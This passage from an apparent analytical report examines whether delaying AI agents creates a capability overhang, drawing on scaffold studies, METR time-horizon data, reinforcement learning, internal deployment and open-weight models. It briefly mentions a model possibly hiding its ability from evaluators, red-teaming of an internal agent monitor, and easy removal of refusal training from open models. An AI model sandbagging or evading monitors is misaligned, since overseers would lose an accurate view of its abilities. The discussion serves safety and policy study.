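| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

The reasoning settings varied, but that can hardly explain the 44-point gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst scores. Opus 4.6 did every task correctly in CORE-Agent, so it isn't simply a bad scaffold. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 more often gave up on the original code and used methods such as reading the answer off a picture of a graph. Across all the runs, agents that repaired the original code succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 68% for agents that rewrote it from scratch.

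An evaluator who had tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have missed almost half of what it could do on this test. Beating a decent simple scaffold is much harder. In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with the leading commercial ones, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. When it recalculated the results from many random samples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

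METR's tasks are not a perfect fit for the commercial scaffolds, which companies design for work in which a person often checks in. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Claude Code's result barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens, so a shortage of tokens does not seem to have held it back. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar outcome for newer models. Four models, including GPT-5.6, worked on 58 chains of coding tasks in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller scaffolds. None of the twelve combinations of a model and a fuller scaffold scored higher than the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and five scored clearly lower, by as much as 29 points.

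Large gains thus come mostly from replacing a scaffold that suits the model badly, and small ones from improving a scaffold that already works. After a delay, developers could probably find a working scaffold quickly by trying several. Further gains might remain after that, because scaffolds differ in which tasks they help with. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds around one model together solved 184 software problems, while the best one alone solved 147. Some of the extra 37 are probably luck, since any agent will solve more problems with five attempts than with one.

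The calculation with *a* equal to *m* assumed that stronger models gain more from a good scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, expected them to gain less. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, and Starace had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have done some of the planning that the better scaffolds supplied. So the study only weakly supports the assumption that better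 models gain more from agency, but it is evidence against expecting the gain to disappear as models improve.

### Specialist scaffolds

Many of the best scaffolds in Gundlach and colleagues' data were written for one benchmark. Such a scaffold can include what its programmer knows about the task, such as which steps to take, when to start again and what a correct answer looks like. It may raise the benchmark score without making the agent better at anything else. Gundlach and colleagues mention this risk but add that many of the specialist scaffolds are fairly general in design.

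Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, investigated how far a general agent can get without this help. On ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold designed for that test outperformed his general agent, even when the general agent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent already had instructions about when to reset, but it closed part of the gap when a short script made that decision instead. Rodionov also raised the agent's average scores on two of three tests by changing one instruction. The new instruction had the agent report difficulties and hand back control, and the program then automatically told it to continue.

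If general scaffolds supply most of what a model needs to act as an agent, agents could spread to every kind of job soon after a delay ends. If agents also need a lot of specialist knowledge, somebody who understands accounting or laboratory work has to build it in for each field, and agents' abilities will rise in smaller steps. Rodionov's results suggest that some of this knowledge can be added in a few lines once somebody has seen an agent fail for lack of it. But a strict delay would have prevented people from running the agent and seeing it fail.

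### One model in 35 scaffolds

The most direct way to measure how much ability an existing model gains as people learn to write better scaffolds is to keep the model fixed and update the scaffold. Comparing scaffolds from the same year cannot show this. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen Code, the scaffold that the Chinese company Alibaba makes for its Qwen models. They ran 35 successive releases, spanning about half a year, with the same open-weight Qwen model on 50 real software faults, twice each.

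The model repaired 30.5% of the faults on average. The rate ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Meanwhile, the average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The newer releases had longer instructions and took more steps, and because the scaffold resends everything at each step, the two increases compounded.

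A test with 50 tasks can easily miss an improvement of a few points, and the ten-minute limit on each run may have cut off newer releases that worked for longer. The model was also rather small, and half a year is short compared with the delays people propose. Releases with many new features did tend to solve more tasks. But if scaffold development were drawing out a lot of unused ability every few months, this test should have shown some of it. METR's experiment with GPT-4, which covered about a year of scaffold development, found no clear gain either. A more demanding test would put a model from 2023 into the best scaffold of 2026.

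In the three-year calculation, agent methods contributed a doubling of task length every year. These two experiments make it doubtful that scaffolds alone could produce that gain, at least for coding models already trained to use tools. If they can't, most of the eightfold jump would have to come from training.

### The dispute over hidden ability

Evaluators test models partly to find out whether they are dangerous, so a hidden reserve of ability would be a problem even without a delay. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 forum post by a researcher who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, argues that evaluators consistently underestimate this reserve because companies move on to the next model before anyone has learned to use the current one well. Many safety plans begin restrictions at a set level of danger, but if tests miss some of a model's abilities,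 it may be far past that level before anyone notices. The author expects the overhang to become noticeable after a pause in AI development, as people keep finding new abilities in existing models.

One commenter thought that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out models' abilities on the tasks they train for. Models may still do worse than they could on messy work whose results are hard to check. Evaluators can allow for this by assuming that a model could do such work as well as it does the tasks it was trained on. The commenter guessed that spending far more computing power on each task might match what ordinary models will do 6 to 12 months later, but at an impractical cost.

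The argument was about whether commercial products are evidence that scaffolds matter. The author pointed out that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that METR does not specialise in building coding agents. A commenter replied that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on a standard coding test with just a command line, against 74% with a better scaffold, and doubted that the best scaffold available three years later would help more than waiting six months for a better model. METR's later comparison with Claude Code and Codex supports the commenter. A commercial scaffold can also be worth paying for because it saves tokens or is pleasant to work with, neither of which raises a time horizon.

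Another commenter asked for a concrete example of a task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation, and said that models seemed to fail at difficult bugs for lack of intelligence. The author answered that being unable to think of an example means little, because people have learned a lot about using models in the past three years and will learn as much again in the next three. Experiments with existing scaffolds can't settle the question, because they leave out techniques that haven't been invented yet. Someone else suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if given the best possible elicitation. The Qwen Code results suggest that half a year of improvements to coding scaffolds is not enough for this.

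Coding may be a poor guide to other work, however, because companies have put so much effort into it. Commenters discussed Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and AI Village, in which agents use ordinary computer programs. Both projects have far fewer resources. One commenter blamed many of the agents' mistakes in these projects on a lack of elicitation, and quoted Anthropic's view that Claude's mistakes in running a real shop were very likely due in large part to missing tools and prompts. Another thought that models were worse at using a computer screen than at writing code. If the first commenter is right, the coding studies understate how much scaffolds could add after a long delay, when companies would have put as little effort into agents for any field as they have now put into agents for running shops.

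One person also worried that elicitation could get harder as models advance, because a very capable model might hold back some of its ability, perhaps only slightly at first, without any obvious sign to an evaluator. They called the argument new and did not hold it strongly. The commenter who expected little from better scaffolds was more concerned about post-training, which had already brought out abilities in reasoning models that earlier methods had missed.

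## Adding agency with large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the training most likely to give models the abilities that scaffolds can't, and it is behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. It takes much longer than writing a scaffold, and the suddenness of the jump in capabilities would depend largely on how much longer it takes.

### Learning from scored attempts

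Developers start by building practice environments. Each one holds a task, the tools and files the task needs, and a program that scores the result. For the shop that charges customers twice, the environment could be a copy of the faulty code with a command line and tests the model can't see. The model attempts the repair many times from the same starting point. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions from successful attempts.

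One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. In its basic form, it weights the adjustment for attempt i by

(rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

where rᵢ is the attempt's own score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The weight covers the whole attempt, including any foolish steps on the way to a success, and it takes many attempts for such accidents to average out.

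*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, contrasts it with training on demonstrations, which can't take a model far beyond the demonstrator. A model that learns from its own attempts may happen to try something that no demonstration contains, such as an extra check, and the update reinforces that behavior if the attempt scores better.

If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens often on long tasks. The model in the earlier example, which gets 90% of its steps right, would complete a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, a training method that scores only outcomes may need exponentially many scores to improve much on the model it started from. Developers can help the model learn by beginning with shorter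 tasks or giving partial credit. But a model built at the end of a long delay would need less of this help, because it would succeed often enough at the start of training to learn from its attempts.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group arrives at its figures. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

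log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted to that agent. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their success rates vary among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

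The figures below come from METR, except for Opus 4.6, where they come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
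| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the best agents can now complete almost all the tasks in the test. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is safer to use than any single figure.

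In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

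### From threefold to tenfold growth

Time horizons used to double about every seven months, or grow roughly 3.3-fold a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.5 months, and suggests that the growth of reinforcement learning may be the cause. METR's own estimates depend a good deal on the starting date and the tasks. With the newer set of tasks, the doubling time is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or 7-fold and 17-fold annual growth. With the older set, it is 109 days since 2024, or almost exactly tenfold annual growth.

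Reinforcement learning could grow so fast because it started from a very small base. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers of most language models used to spend 100 times more computing power on pre-training, the first large run on text, than on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match that performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

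Adding agency with large-scale reinforcement learning is probably the closest recorded precedent for the release of an agency overhang. Large models already existed, a training method was missing, and abilities rose quickly once developers had it, though the rise took years. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves agents with time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given, which *METR Time Horizons* equates to skipping two years of ordinary progress. During those two years, companies sold a series of models, and outsiders could test each one.

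Some people had expected a sharper rise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments that agents might reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

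### Why the scale-up has to slow

Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Suppose that pre-training stays at 100 units of computing power and post-training starts at 1:

| Month | Post-training | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

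The first tenfold increase in post-training compute needs almost no additional hardware, while the third requires more than five times as many computers. Once post-training takes up much of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the fast growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

Fourteen months later, a doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which could still happen. Companies may have found more room to scale than Epoch AI thought, or something else, such as AI's help with research, may now be driving the growth. METR's study of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent speed-up to that help.

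In a post, a reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw signs of a one-off release of the overhang in a stricter measure, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. This length looked nearly flat after GPT-4, rose steeply while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope at a higher level after o3. We would expect this pattern if the overhang had mostly run out. However, the pattern is based on only a few models, and the reader wanted more results before calling it a trend.

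### Other explanations for the speed-up

Some of the acceleration may come from METR's choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models' results and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within this easier range, so it overstates what the first reasoning models added. But over the following year horizons rose from one hour to about twelve, which is entirely above that range.

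The dates fit imperfectly too. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. *METR Time Horizons* cites this as support for the faster trend, but the change came several months before reasoning models appeared. Either companies were already using more reinforcement learning than outsiders knew, or something else started the acceleration. Models may have begun to use more computing power while answering, which the post mentions as a rival explanation.

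GPT-5 offers a better test, because it probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at coding and search. Epoch AI therefore credits post-training for the improvement. But the comparison counts only the computing power used for the final training runs. OpenAI's yearly spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the experiments this paid for may have improved every stage of training. The gains in later models are even harder to attribute to one stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

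So reinforcement learning probably caused a substantial part of the tenfold speed-up, but not all of it. The rest would have come from better models and more computing power, and delaying agents might have little effect on either.

### Whether the ability was already there

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, the stored ability in the overhang argument is real. Researchers test this by letting the original model try a problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual tries were correct. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems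 solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but its attempts became slightly less varied.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices behind a small model's gains from reinforcement learning, which had raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting an untrained model's first two tokens can sometimes bring it close to its trained counterpart.

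A latecomer couldn't get most of this gain with so little work. Zhang and colleagues needed the trained model to identify which tokens to change, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not give the same benefit. The original model may already have had the ability, but someone still had to do the training to find out where the better choices were.

These experiments used short mathematics problems. On longer tasks, it is harder to separate learning new skills from using existing ones more reliably. A model that solves a problem once in four tries can already do it, but one that would complete a hundred-step task once in 38,000 tries can do it only in theory. That is roughly the success rate of a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. If training sharpens its existing skills enough to raise that reliability to 99%, it would finish more than a third of the time. Reinforcement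 learning could therefore produce a large jump in what agents get done even if it adds no new skills. It may also add some, since *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that long training can bring modest real improvements in reasoning.

### What a latecomer would need

A company that delayed building agents would start with a strong model and, if it is large, plenty of computing power. But it would lack practice environments and experience training agents.

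The final training run might be fairly cheap. By Epoch AI's older ratio, it would cost about 1% as much as pre-training. At the growth rate in the table, that ratio reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. A latecomer aiming for 10% would spend $20 million on the run if pre-training had cost $200 million. But OpenAI's billions in spending on research computing suggest that the final run is a small part of the cost of finding out what works. If everyone had delayed agents, the latecomer would have no recent training method to copy.

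Building environments takes human time that computers can't easily replace. Epoch AI names this as one likely reason why reinforcement learning did not grow even faster. When METR enlarged its own task set from 170 tasks to 228, for example, it removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. A training programme would need far more tasks, and a model that practises on a faulty task learns to exploit the fault.

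Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, though newer models came closer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The extrapolation isn't a METR measurement, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the jump in capability from adding agency would be much smaller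 in messy work than in work a program can check.

Long tasks also make training slow. Suppose the practice tasks take a person 16 hours and the agent works four times as fast, so each attempt lasts four hours. Adding machines allows more attempts at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Zhang and colleagues used their model after 460 training steps. At four hours each, 460 steps run one after another would take 77 days. If the tasks took a person one hour instead, the same number of steps would take under five days. Companies can overlap the steps and start with short tasks, so this only roughly explains why training for long tasks takes months.

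The history of reasoning models suggests the same. By March 2025, about six months after the new techniques appeared, METR had added DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to its measurements. OpenAI released GPT-5 eleven months after the techniques appeared, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a model smaller than GPT-4.5 partly because post-training one that large would have taken too long. A developer that started later and already knew the methods might be faster. However, these companies were training models for mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

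After a delay, scaffolds would produce the first agents within days, but reinforcement learning would take perhaps six months to a year to produce agents that could handle much longer tasks. The eightfold jump in the three-year example, which is three extra doublings, could take longer. During the recent speed-up, agents gained about 1.7 more doublings a year than on the old trend, and at that rate three extra doublings would take 21 months. To gain them in three months, a company would need to build its environments and test its methods before the delay ended.

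## Who adds agency first, and what advantage it brings

A company that prepared in this way while its rivals kept to a delay would have capable agents months before they did. It could sell them without competition or use them for its own research. The overhang argument depends on someone adding agency during the delay. That could be a company breaking a promise to wait, but it could also be a developer that keeps its agents for its own staff, a small group that retrains an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), or a government that builds agents for its armed forces.

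### A company that breaks a shared restraint

A leading AI company already has the model, the computers and the engineers. It could build some practice environments without attracting attention, since a coding test for a chat model can also serve as a practice task for an agent.

Selling agents would end the secrecy. Rivals could buy access on the first day, measure what the agents can do and start building their own. The company's lead would therefore last about as long as

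time until rivals notice + time they need to catch up

A company can lengthen the first part by using its agents only in private, but then it earns nothing from them directly.

Suppose every developer but one holds agents back for two years. In the formula used earlier, each year better models double the length of task a system can complete, and better agent methods double it again. After two years, the developers that held back have systems that can complete 4-minute tasks, while the one that didn't has agents that can complete 16-minute tasks. Once the restraint ends, the rest might catch up in two weeks if a simple scaffold is enough, but nine months is more realistic if they need large-scale reinforcement learning.

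If rivals catch up in two weeks, the exception's agents improve only from 16 minutes to 17 in that time. If rivals take nine months, the exception's agents reach 45 minutes, and for most of that time no rival sells anything comparable. Either way, the exception has already had the market to itself for two years.

The lead lasts longer if agents also speed up research on the underlying models. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that models improve roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as without it. Suppose the exception's models improve 1.5 times as fast as the others' until the others have agents too. The table gives the task lengths at the moment when rivals have caught up on agent methods:

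| Do agents speed up model research? | Time rivals need | Developer with agents | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Two weeks | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| No | Nine months | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Yes | Two weeks | 34 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Yes | Nine months | 117 minutes | 45 minutes |

In the last two rows, the exception still has a better model after its rivals have learned to build agents. In the two-week case, that advantage amounts to about five more months at the new, faster pace. This estimate is probably too high, because developers under restraint would still get some help from chat models.

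If developers can add agency quickly, capabilities will jump more when a delay ends, but the first developer to add it will have a shorter lead. A company that expects rivals to match it within two weeks has little to gain from breaking a restraint, unless it expects agents to improve its models or thinks nobody will notice.

### Agents that stay inside the company

A developer that uses its agents only internally needs no outside access and gives outsiders very little to see. Something close to this happened in 2026 with Anthropic's model Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's report on the model, dates the first internal version to 24 February. Anthropic published the report on 7 April without putting the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company held the model back because people could misuse its abilities in cybersecurity and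 biology, and developed the Fable models to release the same level of ability more widely. Fable 5, the first of these to replace the company's flagship, arrived in June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been working for more than three months with a stronger model than most customers could buy.

AI companies have used their own systems heavily in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) collects what they have revealed. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development and that it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

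Outsiders learn about a product on sale through users' complaints, independent tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and internal versions may have fewer safeguards and permission to launch training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use and require quarterly summaries, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and regulators have no independent way to check what a company tells them. Under a 2025 federal bill, regulators could act only once a company released a system to outsiders. Companies do invite some outsiders to examine their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

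*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly release models able to speed up AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously.

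Participants' usual reason for withholding a model was that releasing it helps competitors. Ten also mentioned the shortage of computers, since a machine that serves customers can't run experiments. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten participants cited the need for money as a reason to release. A startup founder said that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. A company could ease this conflict by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one for itself. Any company that depends on outside investors seems unlikely to maintain full secrecy for years, but at least one has already had a private lead of a few months.

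### Retrained open-weight models

A group outside the large companies can download a strong model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can run copies on private systems, where nobody can monitor them, and can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests quite easily. The models are also cheap to run. A simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

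Such a group starts behind, though estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a public closed model reached each open-weight model's score on one broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap in general ability has not been closing steadily.

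For agents, a more relevant measure is the length of task a model can complete, known as its time horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits METR's data and finds that open models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. At its estimated growth rate, closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on separate skills and almost seven on long simulated attacks. The main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't stay on track over so many steps.

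Public tests may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) keeps a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7% on this test, against 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a well-known public coding test, the scores were much closer, at 75.3% and 81.0%. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, and had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones.

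All these figures count from a closed model's public release. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Outsiders can't check whether the first internal version of Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, but if it was, Ergo reached that level about nine months after Anthropic's staff first had a model that capable.

A group with weaker models can still lead on agents while the large companies hold back. In the example, after two years of restraint, the companies' systems can handle 4-minute tasks. A group whose model is six months behind would pass them with slightly more than six months' worth of agent methods, and with the full two years' worth it would reach 11-minute tasks. The group could afford scaffolds and light training, but probably not large-scale reinforcement learning. Its lead would end soon after the large companies decided to respond.

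However, today's open-weight models already work as agents, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Epoch AI lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

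### Governments and their armed forces

A government has more ways to get a strong model than anyone else. It can fund a laboratory, put pressure on a company at home, retrain an open-weight model or steal a closed one. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that thieves could use stolen software to build more powerful systems without first recruiting skilled researchers. Clymer and colleagues expected that defending against the most capable attackers would take years and require far more than leading AI companies were doing.

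Secrecy laws would let a government hide its agent project better than any company could. A government also doesn't need revenue from its agents, so it could keep a lead private for longer. But if it relied on a company's model and engineers, it would gain no more ability than the company could have gained itself.

Armed forces want agents where people are scarce or slow. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and how operational pressure led some of those pilots to approve decisions without scrutinizing them. The Pentagon had insisted that it would always keep a human in the loop, but by 2019, Gwern writes, its papers had begun to discuss weapons that people could audit only afterwards. This example mostly concerns autonomy, since a drone can be allowed to fire on its own without being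 able to plan a long campaign. But a military that gives up human approval to save time would also value systems that can plan.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's essay is mainly about a more general incentive to build agents. Some people had proposed building only "tool AIs", which give information and leave every action to a person. Gwern argues that agents will beat them economically, because a process can't go faster than its slowest part allows. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Suppose a programmer repairing the shop's payment code spends 18 minutes pasting and testing for every 2 minutes that the chat model takes. A model ten times as fast shortens the job only from 20 minutes to 18.2, while letting an agent do the testing saves far more.

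Human checking may also become less useful as the systems improve. In chess tournaments where people and computers played as teams, the human partner used to add a lot. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next. An agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool, so in principle it never has to do worse than one. This argument fits language models less well, since they gained most of their knowledge from text before developers added agency. And if acting is necessary for the best thinking, holding agents back would also hold back the models, and less unused ability would build up. Gwern's economic argument therefore supports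 the overhang argument's claim that somebody will add agency, but the argument about intelligence weakens its claim that models will keep improving while agents are delayed.

Companies' behaviour since then mostly supports the economic argument. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the firms furthest ahead in using AI have the same models as everyone else but delegate more work to agents, and that their lead is growing. But OpenAI sells those agents, and successful firms may just be quicker to try new tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, adds that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them on harder problems, even if nobody set out to build an agent. If so, a delay would need rules on how companies train models as well as on what they sell.

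Gwern accepts that laws or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The advantages of agents make it likely that somebody will want to build them, but don't determine how soon anyone will succeed.

### The reckless rival as an excuse

Some critics object that overhang arguments rely on an unnamed actor who will build the dangerous system without caution as soon as it becomes easy. A company can then present its own haste as responsible by arguing that a careful developer should get there first. But its haste may help produce that rival, because a company that hurries shows that agents sell, publishes methods, and gives chipmakers a reason to design hardware for agents. Followers can also train their models on recordings of the company's agents, as researchers did with GPT-5 and GLM-4.5.

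The usual argument against stepping aside is that one developer who does so slows progress only slightly and leaves the opportunity to others. This is plausible now that several companies are within months of each other. But it applies only to stopping alone, and a rule that slowed every developer would address the problem as well as rushing would.

A company that wants to justify racing also has to explain what being first would achieve. If rivals can add agency in two weeks, the company has only two weeks to set a good example. A nine-month lead would give it more time, but if agency takes that long to add, the jump the company was trying to prevent would be less sudden. Racing makes most sense if agents speed up research enough for a short lead to grow, but a careless leader would also do the most damage in that case. A company can release agents gradually without racing, because it can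 deploy existing agents without training stronger models any sooner.

### Restraint by one company, one country or many

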